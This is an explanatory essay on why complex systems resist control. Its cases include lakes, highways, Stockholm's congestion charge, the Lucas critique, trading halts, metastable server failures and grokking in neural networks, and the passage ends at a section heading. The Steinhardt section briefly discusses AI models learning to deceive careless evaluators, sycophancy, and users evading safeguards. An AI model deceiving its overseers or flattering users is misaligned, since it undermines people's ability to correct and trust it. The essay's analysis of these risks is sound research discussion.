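### Time to act after a warning

A warning is useful only if it arrives while action can still work. Pace and colleagues had more than two weeks' warning, which was plenty because they could stop adding nutrients the same day. A lake surrounded by farms keeps receiving phosphorus from the soil long after farmers stop spreading fertiliser, and its own sediment may release more. Lake Veluwe took about 17 years to become clear throughout after the large cut in phosphorus.

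Some treatments also have to start early. Managers have added nitrogen to small lakes to suppress cyanobacteria that thrive when nitrogen is scarce. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* reports that this worked only if they added it early in the summer, before blooms appeared, and that the effect lasted one year. A warning two weeks before a bloom might come too late for this treatment.

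Some triggers give no useful warning. On Caribbean reefs, fishing had removed most of the fish that eat algae, but sea urchins ate the algae instead, and the corals could still recover from a hurricane in 1981. Then, as Scheffer and Carpenter describe, a disease struck the dense urchin populations and algae rapidly overgrew the reefs. Someone monitoring only the corals would have had little reason to worry, but counting the species that ate algae could have revealed, without any statistics on variance, that the reef depended on one of them.

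In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledges that the intense, continuous measurement his method requires may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. He still recommends it where the stakes are high, because these ecosystem changes tend to be hard to reverse once they are under way.

Replacing the world's energy system takes decades, and so does the Atlantic Ocean's response. According to Drijfhout and colleagues, its circulation could pass the point of no return 50 to 100 years before it shuts down. A statistical signal strong enough to convince everybody would probably come after that point. In 2025 Iceland's government classified a possible collapse as a national security risk without waiting for such a signal, because the decision did not require knowing the date.

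Pace drew a similar conclusion about lakes, telling the University of Virginia that reducing nutrients from the start would be better than relying on warnings. In Scheffer's equation, a lake whose nutrient supply stays below 0.39 has no turbid state, so a storm or a missed warning can't leave it permanently turbid.

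## Attempts to steer roads, markets and computer networks

People who live or work in a system, unlike phosphorus in a lake, can respond to a policy in ways that undo it. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has argued from such cases that artificial neural networks will also be hard to control. His argument is an analogy, so it depends on what happened when people tried to steer other systems. Researchers and regulators have measured some of the results for roads, markets and large computer services.

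### The argument from other systems to deep networks

In *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023), Steinhardt counts deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind chatbots, as complex adaptive systems, along with cities, markets, ecosystems and cultures. He argues that such systems are hard to control because emergence prevents engineers from tracing a failure to a single component, and feedback can make the system resist a change or react out of proportion to it. For example, a new highway attracts more drivers, and a predator brought in to control an invasive species also eats native ones.

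Engineers usually make systems safe through reliability, modularity and redundancy, but Steinhardt argues that none of these is enough for complex adaptive systems. A government can make a message more reliable by testing it on many audiences and repeating it through many channels, but the repetition may cause a backlash. Modules don't stay separate in these systems, and the branches of the US government, for example, have extended their power beyond their original scope. Redundancy keeps a machine working when a part breaks, but it also helps an adaptive system get around attempts to control it. If a city closes one street to traffic, the cars may use the next one.

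Deep networks share some of these features. They often learn several copies of one function, so disabling one copy may change little. Their structure comes from training rather than a designer's plan, and new behaviours appear as networks grow. Researchers recognised some of these behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear, only after running large automated tests.

Steinhardt proposes several remedies:

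- Avoid gradual incentives towards bad behaviour. A low dose of antibiotic lets bacteria evolve resistance step by step, and a network that first learns under careless human evaluators could learn to deceive them and then improve as they do. Training should therefore begin with high-quality oversight.
- Decide not to build some systems at all, as biologists do with certain engineered viruses.
- Use a variety of models, so that they don't all share the same faults and can check one another.
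- Avoid feedback loops that rapidly increase a system's abilities or change its goals.
- Make a small system safe and keep it safe as it grows, instead of trying to repair a large one at the end of training.
- Train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

Steinhardt argues that groups of artificial neurons could act like agents, even though a single neuron only does arithmetic and, unlike a driver or a firm, has no aims of its own. He compares these groups to compulsions in a human brain, which can produce reasons for continuing them, although no single brain cell has a compulsion. He also points out that a network is part of a larger system of users, other programs and the internet, and that users look for ways around its safeguards.

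The second reply is stronger, because people certainly adapt to a chatbot even if its parameters never change after training. The first reply establishes only a possibility, and Steinhardt himself wrote in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had made a similar case in 2022, drawing heavily on *The Systems Bible*, a 1975 book of maxims by John Gall. Two of the maxims are that a system's structure does not ordinarily reveal how it will fail, and that a large system does not behave like a small one of the same design. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that nobody will make AI safe by reasoning alone, and that a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. They also treated the AI research community as a complex system and recommended spreading effort over many lines of research. Gall's maxims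 summarise experience, but he gives no count of the cases in which they were wrong.

Steinhardt's examples have the same weakness. GPT-4 produced them at his request, and they come without measurements. A reader also commented on the post that most of them describe a single attempt. A controller who can try again learns something from each failure, so evidence about control should include what happened on later attempts.

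### New roads and new traffic

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured the effect in Steinhardt's highway example by comparing interstate highways and traffic in 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their preferred estimate is that 10% more lane-kilometres of interstate lead to 10.3% more vehicle-kilometres driven on interstates, so traffic per lane stays almost the same.

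A correlation between roads and traffic would not show that new roads cause more traffic, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for differences in road length that were unrelated to recent demand. They used a highway plan from 1947, a railway map from 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. All three help to predict where interstates run today, but a railway company in 1898, for example, is unlikely to have planned for commuters a century later. This method gave an estimate of 1.03. The estimates were similar without correcting for this problem (0.86) and when comparing changes within each area over time (1.00).

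The explanation is that driving costs time as well as money. People add trips until the delay makes another one not worth taking. A new lane reduces the delay, and trips that were not worthwhile before now are. Duranton and Turner estimated where the extra traffic came from:

| Source of new interstate traffic | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| More driving by households | 9–39% |
| More trucks | 19–29% |
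| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Traffic from other roads | 0–10% |

Very little of the traffic came from nearby streets, so drivers changing routes were not its main source. Public transport had no measurable effect on total traffic, presumably because other drivers filled the road space freed by people who took the bus.

These results confirm that congestion persists despite new roads, but not that new roads make it worse, as they do in Steinhardt's example. The margin of error around 1.03 runs from about 0.8 to 1.25, which allows for slightly more or slightly less traffic per lane. The results also don't show that the roads were useless, since more people and goods travelled.

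### The Stockholm congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers 1 to 2 euros each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday, depending on the hour. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, followed the results until 2011. The history is unusually informative because the city switched the charge on, off and on again:

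| Period | Charge | Traffic across the ring, compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | On | −28% |
| March to June 2006 | On | about −21% |
| August 2006 to July 2007 | Off | about −5 to −10% |
| August to December 2007 | On | −19% |
| 2008 to mid-2011 | On | −18 to −20% |

After allowing for changes in employment, fuel prices and car ownership, Börjesson and colleagues found that the effect lasted, with traffic across the ring down 21% in 2006 and 22% in 2011. Critics had expected it to wear off as drivers got used to paying or new drivers filled the empty road space. Nearly all the commuters who stopped driving across the ring switched to public transport. Traffic on the uncharged bypass rose by only about 5%, roughly in line with employment.

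A new lane makes driving easier, which attracts extra drivers who use up the improvement. A congestion charge also frees road space that attracts drivers, but they have to pay to use it, so the charge continues to discourage trips. Duranton and Turner concluded from their results that congestion pricing was the main remaining candidate for reducing congestion. They studied American cities, and nobody tested both policies in Stockholm, so the evidence for the two policies comes from different places. It is still strong enough to show that some attempts to control traffic can work.

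While Stockholm's congestion charge was off after the trial, traffic did not quite return to its old level. Some drivers may have discovered a better way to travel, or bought a motorcycle and kept using it. This is a mild form of hysteresis, but roadworks and faulty equipment make the size of the effect uncertain. Most drivers came back within weeks, so the trial had not moved traffic into a second stable state that would last without the charge, and Stockholm had to keep charging.

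Raising the charge also had less effect than introducing it. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that the original peak charge of 2 euros cut peak traffic across the ring by 22%, while an increase to 3.50 euros in 2016 cut it by another 5%. The drivers who cared most about the price had already stopped crossing the ring at peak times. Employers usually paid the charge for company cars, and the number of company cars crossing the ring rose by 4%. An official who used the effect of the original charge to predict the effect of the increase would have greatly overestimated the fall in traffic.

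Gothenburg only partly repeated Stockholm's results when it introduced a similar congestion charge in 2013. In the first year, a 1% increase in the cost of a trip reduced traffic by about 0.7% in both cities. By 2011 the reduction had grown to 0.86% in Stockholm, but by 2015 it had fallen to 0.52% in Gothenburg. Börjesson and Kristoffersson suggest that drivers in Gothenburg had fewer alternatives. Only about a quarter of commuters crossing its ring used public transport, compared with three quarters in Stockholm.

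Voters are also part of the system. Support for Stockholm's congestion charges was 36% just before the trial, 52% once it had started and over 70% in 2011. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, a paper published by the OECD, reports that support slipped slightly after the authorities revised the charges.

### The Lucas critique

Drivers respond to a charge when they have to pay it. People in an economy also respond to what they expect a government to do, so a policy can invalidate the data it was based on. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the practice of predicting the effects of new policies from relationships estimated from past data. He argued that these relationships depended on how people had behaved under the old policies, so a change of policy could change the relationships too.

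The standard example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

u = 6 − ½(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. When prices rise faster than expected, firms see higher prices for their goods before wages catch up, and they hire more workers. If people have always expected 2%, this becomes u = 7 − ½π, and a graph of past data shows a reliable trade-off. A government that wants unemployment of 4% might then aim for inflation of 6%.

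At first this works. But once people expect 6% inflation, wage agreements allow for it, and unemployment goes back to 6%. The country now has higher inflation and no extra jobs. If the government then returns inflation to 2% before expectations have adjusted, unemployment rises to 8% for a time. The graph was accurate, but it left out expectations, whose effect did not show in the data because they had not varied in the past.

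Something like this happened in the United States. Unemployment averaged 3.5% in 1969, with inflation of about 5.5%. By 1980 unemployment was 7.1% and inflation was 13.5%. Sharp rises in oil prices also contributed, so these figures don't show how much of the change was due to expectations.

Lucas's critique applies to any coarse-grained variable that a controller uses to steer a system. Such a variable may predict the system's future well for decades and stop doing so once someone acts on it. But the critique doesn't imply that economies are uncontrollable. In the example, a government that understands the full equation can still choose the rate of inflation, but it can't use inflation to hold unemployment below 6% unless it keeps surprising people. Many central banks now announce an inflation target to influence expectations.

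### The flash crash and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, a fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

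High volume normally means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, fast automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. The selling program then sold faster, because its rule was to sell 900 contracts a minute at a volume of 10,000 and 4,500 at a volume of 50,000. Other analysts have disputed how much this program contributed to the crash, but its rule was obviously flawed because it relied on volume to measure demand even when the other traders' behaviour had made that measure unreliable.

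An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some sold for a cent. The recovery in futures suggests that interrupting the feedback for a few seconds was enough to stop their fall, although the price might have recovered anyway.

Regulators responded with more pauses. From June 2010, trading in a large US share stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Limits on how far a price could move later replaced this rule. Trading across the whole market also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and the next threshold is 13%. Falls in March 2020 triggered the first halt on four days, and the index did not reach the second threshold on any of them.

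China tried a similar rule in January 2016, which paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. Shares reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Many observers blamed traders who hurried to sell before a halt could trap them. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which gave traders good reason to sell quickly.

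A trading halt can interrupt a fall in prices or speed it up, depending on whether traders can see it coming and what they lose by waiting. Neither country's experience shows this conclusively, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen on those days without the rule.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Computer services are a clearer example of two stable states, because engineers know the rules the parts follow. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes failures in which a service that runs on many computers stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. Its examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook. A brief trigger, such as a spike in demand, overloads the service, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded. The loop often consists of retries, the repeat requests that programs send when they get no answer.

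Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second and users send 600 new ones each second. The server answers requests in order of arrival. If a user's program gets no answer within one second, it tries again, and it gives up after two retries. The server gets no signal when a program stops waiting, so it still works through the old requests.

If the server freezes for half a second, 300 requests build up. The server has 400 requests per second of spare capacity, so it clears them in less than a second, before any program times out. If it freezes for ten seconds, every program starts to retry, and arrivals rise from 600 to 1,800 per second. By the time the server restarts, about 16,000 requests are waiting. A new request then has to wait 16 seconds, but its sender times out after one. The server runs at full speed but produces nothing useful, and because requests still arrive at 1,800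 per second, the queue grows by 800 every second.

Whether this state can last depends on the number of new requests:

| New requests per second | Arrivals when all succeed | Arrivals when all time out | Lasting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 900 | Working |
| 600 | 600 | 1,800 | Working or overloaded |
| 1,100 | Not possible | 3,300 | Overloaded |

Between 333 and 1,000 new requests per second, the server can stay in either state, much as a lake can be clear or turbid at the same nutrient supply. Operators can end the overload by cutting new requests to 300 per second. Total arrivals then fall to 900 per second, the queue shrinks by 100 per second, and the server recovers after about two and a half minutes. Operators can then let all 600 new requests per second back in. Emptying the queue also works here, because the remaining retries are too few to refill it.

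A designer can also remove the bad state. If programs limit their retries to 10% of new requests, arrivals can't exceed 660 per second, and the server recovers from a freeze of any length. This illustrates both halves of Steinhardt's argument. Retries are a standard way to make a service reliable, but here they prevent it from recovering. A designer who knows about this loop can stop it with a simple rule.

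Finding such loops before they cause a failure is harder. Bronson and colleagues consider it an open problem to build systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has yet identified. In *Modeling Metastability*, Haeberlen (2025) has since sketched a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing theory, simulations and imitation services to work out when a service is vulnerable. These methods can test for a loop only if the engineer's model includes it.

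### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon's account of its October 2025 outage describes a failure of this kind. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, a timing fault between two automatic programs erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services in northern Virginia relied on. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 the next morning, more than two and a half hours later.

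The service that rents out virtual servers did not recover when the database did. Its management system must hold a current lease, a kind of regular check-in, for each physical machine, and many leases had lapsed while the database was unavailable. The system tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that renewals timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, a state Amazon calls "congestive collapse".

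Engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted some of the management computers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, but a backlog of network updates caused further delays. Customers could not start new servers normally until 1:50 in the afternoon, more than eleven hours after the original fault had gone.

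The engineers returned the system to its intended state using the two methods that work in the simple example, but they had not foreseen the problem. Amazon said afterwards that it would test this recovery process at scale and limit incoming work according to the length of the queue.

### How the choice of cases biases the evidence

A single case can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Amazon's outage proves that a large service can stay overloaded after the cause is gone, and Stockholm proves that a city can reduce traffic for years. Estimates of how often such things happen can vary widely depending on how people collect cases.

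In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports from companies of many sizes. They attribute at least four of fifteen major Amazon outages over a decade to metastable failures. This is good evidence that such failures are an important cause of large outages, but it doesn't show how often a brief fault leads to a metastable failure. If 998 of a company's 1,000 brief faults in a year clear up within seconds, only the other two will lead to public reports. Someone who reads only those reports would conclude that brief faults usually escalate.

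In a blog review, Brooker (2021) praised the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research were already very familiar with the kind of failure it describes.

Steinhardt chose his examples because control had gone wrong. Someone who instead listed successes, such as the eradication of smallpox through vaccination and the removal of lead from petrol almost everywhere, could conclude that complex systems are easy to control. The Stockholm example may be biased towards success, because Edinburgh and Manchester also tried to introduce congestion charges but never adopted them, so they have no traffic data to compare. Duranton and Turner largely avoided this selection bias by including every metropolitan area with interstate highways in all three years, whether or not its roads had relieved congestion.

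Even an unbiased set of cases would be weak evidence of how often attempts to control a deep network will fail, because roads and deep networks differ in too many ways. The cases are more useful as a source of specific questions, such as whether feedback undoes a correction or whether a measure will still mean the same thing after developers start training on it. Researchers can investigate these questions directly by copying a network, changing one part of its training and comparing the results, whereas nobody can rerun the American economy from 1969 with different policies.

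## Abrupt changes during the training of neural networks

Designers of a neural network specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks. What a network has learned can change abruptly. A network may fail on new examples for thousands of training steps and then start getting nearly all of them right, and a large network may manage a task at which smaller ones of the same design fail. Many researchers describe such changes as jumps between stable states. They can test this description better than ecologists can, because they can retrain a network from the same starting point, changing only one thing.

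### Loss as a landscape

A network computes its output from its input and a list of adjustable numbers called weights. Its loss measures how far its outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. In the landscape picture, the ball's position is the whole list of weights, which may have billions of entries, and the height at that position is the loss.

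The solutions that fit a neural network's training data are often connected, rather than lying in separate hollows with hills between them. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. In its only training example, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, so the solutions form a straight, level valley. But if the inputs are 1 and 0, the model's answer is w₁, which varies along the valley. The model's behaviour on new examples can therefore change completely while its training loss stays at zero.

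Large networks often have many more weights than they need to fit their training examples, so their loss landscapes contain similar valleys in many dimensions. In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler trained pairs of networks separately and found curved paths between them along which the loss hardly rose, although it was much higher on the straight line between them. Two solutions that look like separate minima can therefore belong to one valley, in which case there is no barrier height to put into Kramers' formula.

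Training noise also differs from heat. Most training methods estimate the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples, so the choice of batch randomly shifts the weights. If the network fits every example exactly, every batch gives a slope of zero and the noise stops, whereas the molecules in a warm liquid never stop moving. The noise is also stronger in some directions than in others. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that an equation with simple random noise is still often a usable approximation. Khanh (2026) suggests in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* describing training by a quasipotential instead of the loss, because training never reaches thermal equilibrium. That proposal is speculative, and it still assumes equally strong noise everywhere.

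### Grokking on modular addition

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported an abrupt change that has become the standard test case. They trained networks on small arithmetic tables, such as addition modulo a prime number p, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. With p = 59, 57 + 5 = 3. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, and a researcher might train the network on 40% of them and test it on the rest. The network soon memorises every training sum but does little better than guessing on the others. Long afterwards, with training accuracy still at 100%, test accuracy climbs steeply to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues called this "grokking".

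Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the inner workings of such a network in 2023. It represented numbers as angles on circles and combined them using the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, a method that also works for sums that were not in the training data. The network developed the parts of this method gradually during the long plateau, so the steep rise in test accuracy hid slower progress inside the network.

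Most grokking experiments use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. It keeps changing a network even when the network already fits the training data. Memorising the sums takes larger weights than computing them, so weight decay favours the general method.

### The free energy of a solution

A network can fit the training sums by memorising the answers or by computing them, so the training loss can't distinguish the two. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, also takes into account the weight settings near each solution. A solution is more probable if many of them do almost as well.

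The "local learning coefficient", λ, measures this room. Near a solution, the weight settings with a loss within a small amount ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε falls. In the example with two weights, only their sum matters, so the good settings form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. If each weight mattered separately, the good settings would form a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. A low λ means the network can change in many directions without doing worse.

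With n training examples, the data effectively rule out weights whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum L. That leaves a volume of about n^(−λ), and each setting in it gives the data a probability of about exp(−nL). The free energy is minus the logarithm of the product of these two factors:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 10. B fits better but leaves less room. The two free energies are equal when 0.01n = 8 log n, at about 7,100 examples:

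| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 |
| 20,000 | 2,019.8 | 1,899.0 |

The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. Since probability is proportional to e^(−F), the change from A to B is fairly sharp. With 6,600 examples, A is about 80 times as probable as B, and with 7,600, B is about 90 times as probable as A. This resembles a first-order transition, with the number of examples as the control parameter.

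Grokking happens while the number of examples stays fixed, so this formula cannot predict when it will occur. Cullen and colleagues therefore separate the question of which solution has the lower free energy from that of when training moves the network there. If a memorising solution has a λ of 50, a general one has a λ of 20, and both fit perfectly, the general solution has the lower free energy for any number of examples above one. With 1,400 examples the difference is 30 × log 1,400, or about 217, but a network can still go on memorising for thousands of steps.

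They also derived λ exactly for a simple network whose hidden units square their inputs. For addition modulo 59, each hidden unit has 118 input weights and 59 output weights. Doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so only 176 of the 177 directions affect it, and each unit adds 88 to λ as long as the network is not too wide. A solution that effectively uses fewer units has a lower λ. In their experiments, estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalisation. This makes λ useful for studying the change, but doesn't yet show that it can predict it.

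### A test of whether free energy predicts the wait

Under the Arrhenius law in chemistry, the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on its activation energy. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a similar rule, in which the wait between memorising and grokking depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two states. He trained 500 small networks on 40% of the sums in addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Across those 168 runs, the logarithm of the wait tended to fall as the free-energy difference rose, which he considers consistent with the hypothesis, but the difference explained little of the variation.

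Even the direction of the effect is hard to interpret. The paper defines the difference as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after it, but states that this difference is negative, which would mean that the free energy rose. Leaving out the 332 other runs may also have distorted the result, because the data exclude any network that would have grokked later.

In a second experiment, Lakkapragada trained 60 tiny networks of a kind whose loss drops abruptly several times during training. The fitted line sloped upwards with one method of detecting the drops and downwards with a cruder one. He called the experiment inconclusive.

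Both experiments compared the free energies of states, but in Kramers' formula the wait depends on the height of the barrier between them. In the double well, the two are related, because tilting the track to the right lowers the right hollow and also shrinks the climb out of the left one. But in other landscapes, a deep hollow can lie behind a high hill. A weak correlation is therefore about what one would expect if barriers controlled the wait and were loosely related to the differences in free energy, so the test neither supports nor refutes the idea of escape over a barrier. Lakkapragada lists finding a way to estimate the barriers as future work.

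### Grokking without noise

Other evidence suggests that grokking often involves no escape. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026) trained networks on all the training examples at every step, which eliminated batch noise, and the networks still grokked. Runs with different random starting weights also took similar times. In one condition, the median over 16 runs was 13,426 steps, with a 95% interval from 13,045 to 13,817. If the waits were memoryless, like the ball's in its hollow, a median from 16 runs would typically be off by about a third.

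A plateau followed by a rapid change can occur without a barrier. On the level track of the double well, a ball released 0.001 to the right of the hilltop takes 4.6 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 1.7 more to reach 0.5. It starts slowly only because the slope near the top is very gentle.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, worked out a model that behaves like this. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, is the label times a small number ε, and the other inputs are pure noise. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the model can fit nearly all the training labels through chance correlations, and it does so quickly. Its use of the core feature depends on the product of two weights, u and v, and so grows slowly while both are small. Let θ = εuv, which is 1 when the core feature does all the work. Once the noise weights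 have settled, and without weight decay,

dθ/dt = 2εq θ(1 − θ).

Here q is the share of the variation in the labels that the noise inputs can't fit, about 1 − 360/400 = 0.1. The solution is an S-shaped curve. To get 95% of new examples right, θ has to reach about 0.83. If ε is 0.01 and θ starts at 0.001, the equations give these approximate times:

| Change to the set-up | Time to 95% test accuracy |
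|---|---|
| None | 4,200 |
| Signal ε twice as strong | 2,100 |
| 800 examples instead of 400 | 660 |
| θ starts at 0.01 | 3,100 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 5,200 |
| Weight decay of 0.001 | Never |

More data helps most here, because doubling the examples raises q from 0.1 to 0.55. Making the start ten times larger shortens the time by only about a quarter. In Gning and Dohmatob's experiments, the time test accuracy took to reach its target agreed with their predictions.

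While weight decay stays below εq, the memorising state in this model is a saddle rather than a stable state, and training from almost every starting point eventually moves away from it. As weight decay rises towards εq, the final value of θ falls smoothly to zero, just as the number of sick people does at the epidemic threshold. The change is abrupt over time, even though the final state varies continuously with weight decay, the control parameter. The model leaves out one hard part of real learning, which is finding the useful feature. That feature is supplied in advance, and the network only has to learn to rely on it.

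### Delaying grokking by holding the weights large

In modular addition, several research groups had noticed that networks grok when their weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, has fallen to a particular value. Khanh and colleagues found the same for addition modulo 59, at a norm of about 55. They then asked whether grokking requires this value. After the network had memorised its examples, they rescaled all its weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen level:

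| Norm, relative to its usual value at grokking | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at all four weight norms, so no particular norm is necessary, but grokking took much longer with larger weights. Between 0.85 and 1.25, the time to grok grew roughly exponentially with the norm. None of the networks held at 1.30 had grokked by 20,000 steps. The researchers had once concluded from runs of that length that a high norm prevents grokking, but longer runs showed that a high norm only delays it.

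When the weights were rescaled only once, their norm returned to its usual course as training continued, and the time to grok stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting with small weights had no lasting effect either. Like Stockholm's congestion charge, the intervention worked only while it stayed in place.

The speed-up from holding the norm low was indistinguishable from the effect of stronger weight decay, so the clearest result is the delay at high norms. But many modern networks include layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and largely cancels changes in the size of the weights. In such a network, holding a group of weights large at most doubled the wait. Critics cited in the paper have observed grokking without weight decay and while the norm was rising. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion paper,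 compared networks with matched norms and concluded that a fall in spectral entropy is a more immediate signal than the norm that generalisation is coming. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's representation is spread over its possible directions.

Weight decay can also be used to predict the delay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026) reasoned that weight decay shrinks the norm by a constant fraction each step, so the time to fall from the memorising norm to the lower one should grow with the logarithm of their ratio. In their experiments, the squared norm fell by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5, at a fitted rate of about 0.0014 per step. Ignoring constant factors, this gives delays of about 1,400 to 2,400 steps. Doubling the weight decay should roughly halve the delay, and 293 runs broadly followed this pattern.

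At memorisation, their method predicted the remaining delay with an average error of 34.6% over 60 runs. If the prediction is 10,000 steps, the network will typically grok some 3,500 steps earlier or later. That is accurate enough to decide how long to keep training a small network, but not to time a safety check. The theory also treats a fall in the norm as necessary for any delay. This can't be true in general, because Gning and Dohmatob's model groks without weight decay. It may hold only in settings like the one the theory assumes.

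### The dispute over sudden abilities

Abrupt changes also seem to appear when researchers compare finished language models of different sizes. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137 examples. In three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) was right 1% of the time, compared with 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The last two models differ thirteenfold in size, so these results can't show how steep the jump between them was.

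Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent. As the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Accuracy on each digit improves smoothly, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic mostly became smooth curves.

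The digit example shows that a smooth change can produce a sharp score, but not that every sharp score arises this way. In the 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object that partial credit can also be misleading. If the right answer is 9,724, a model that answers 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They add that some tasks, including one in modular arithmetic, showed jumps even with partial credit.

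A total score can also hide opposite trends. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wu and Lo, who divided test questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on the hard questions first got worse and then improved, while results on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. For a time the two trends cancelled out, so the total barely changed. Once both were rising, the total improved suddenly, although no ability had appeared all at once.

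The choice of measure can hide an abrupt change or make a gradual one look abrupt. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of 3.6 million parameters to produce Shakespeare-like text letter by letter. They report an abrupt shift from fragments to real words that was not visible in the loss. But one of their measures counts correct words, and a word is correct only if all its letters are, so steady improvement on letters could also make this measure rise steeply.

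### Two outcomes at the same size

By 2026 the dispute was no longer only about whether the jumps were real or artefacts of scoring. Berti and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which an ability usually appears, the runs split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, but any single series of models could seem to jump, depending on which cluster each model fell into. Tests with 80 runs of partly reset language models also produced separate clusters, which remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss.

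Finding two outcomes under the same conditions is better evidence for two states than a jump in one curve. It still does not prove that both states are stable, because some of the networks that failed might have succeeded with more training, as the networks with high weight norms did.

Sun and Wang (2025) studied a much larger population of published language models, 1,186 on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any test. This can be consistent with the clusters, because models differ in their data and training as well as in size. If each model changes abruptly but at a different size, the average changes gradually, as it would for lakes that turn turbid at different phosphorus levels. The population study is a better guide to what a typical larger model will do, and the repeated runs to how an individual model changes.

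Berti and colleagues adopt the stricter standard of Krakauer and colleagues, which requires evidence from inside the network. They report that most of the 137 listed abilities have not been tested against this standard.

Predictions of when an ability will appear are improving, but some of the tests are easy. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* fits an S-shaped curve to each of 12 abilities and claims to predict unseen results four times as accurately as a power law. A power law is easy to beat here because it never levels off, while a score that starts near zero and can't exceed 100% will often follow an S-shape. Another approach uses the loss during general training. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that several abilities appeared once this loss fell below a certain value, largely regardless of the model's size.

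### Moving a transition with data

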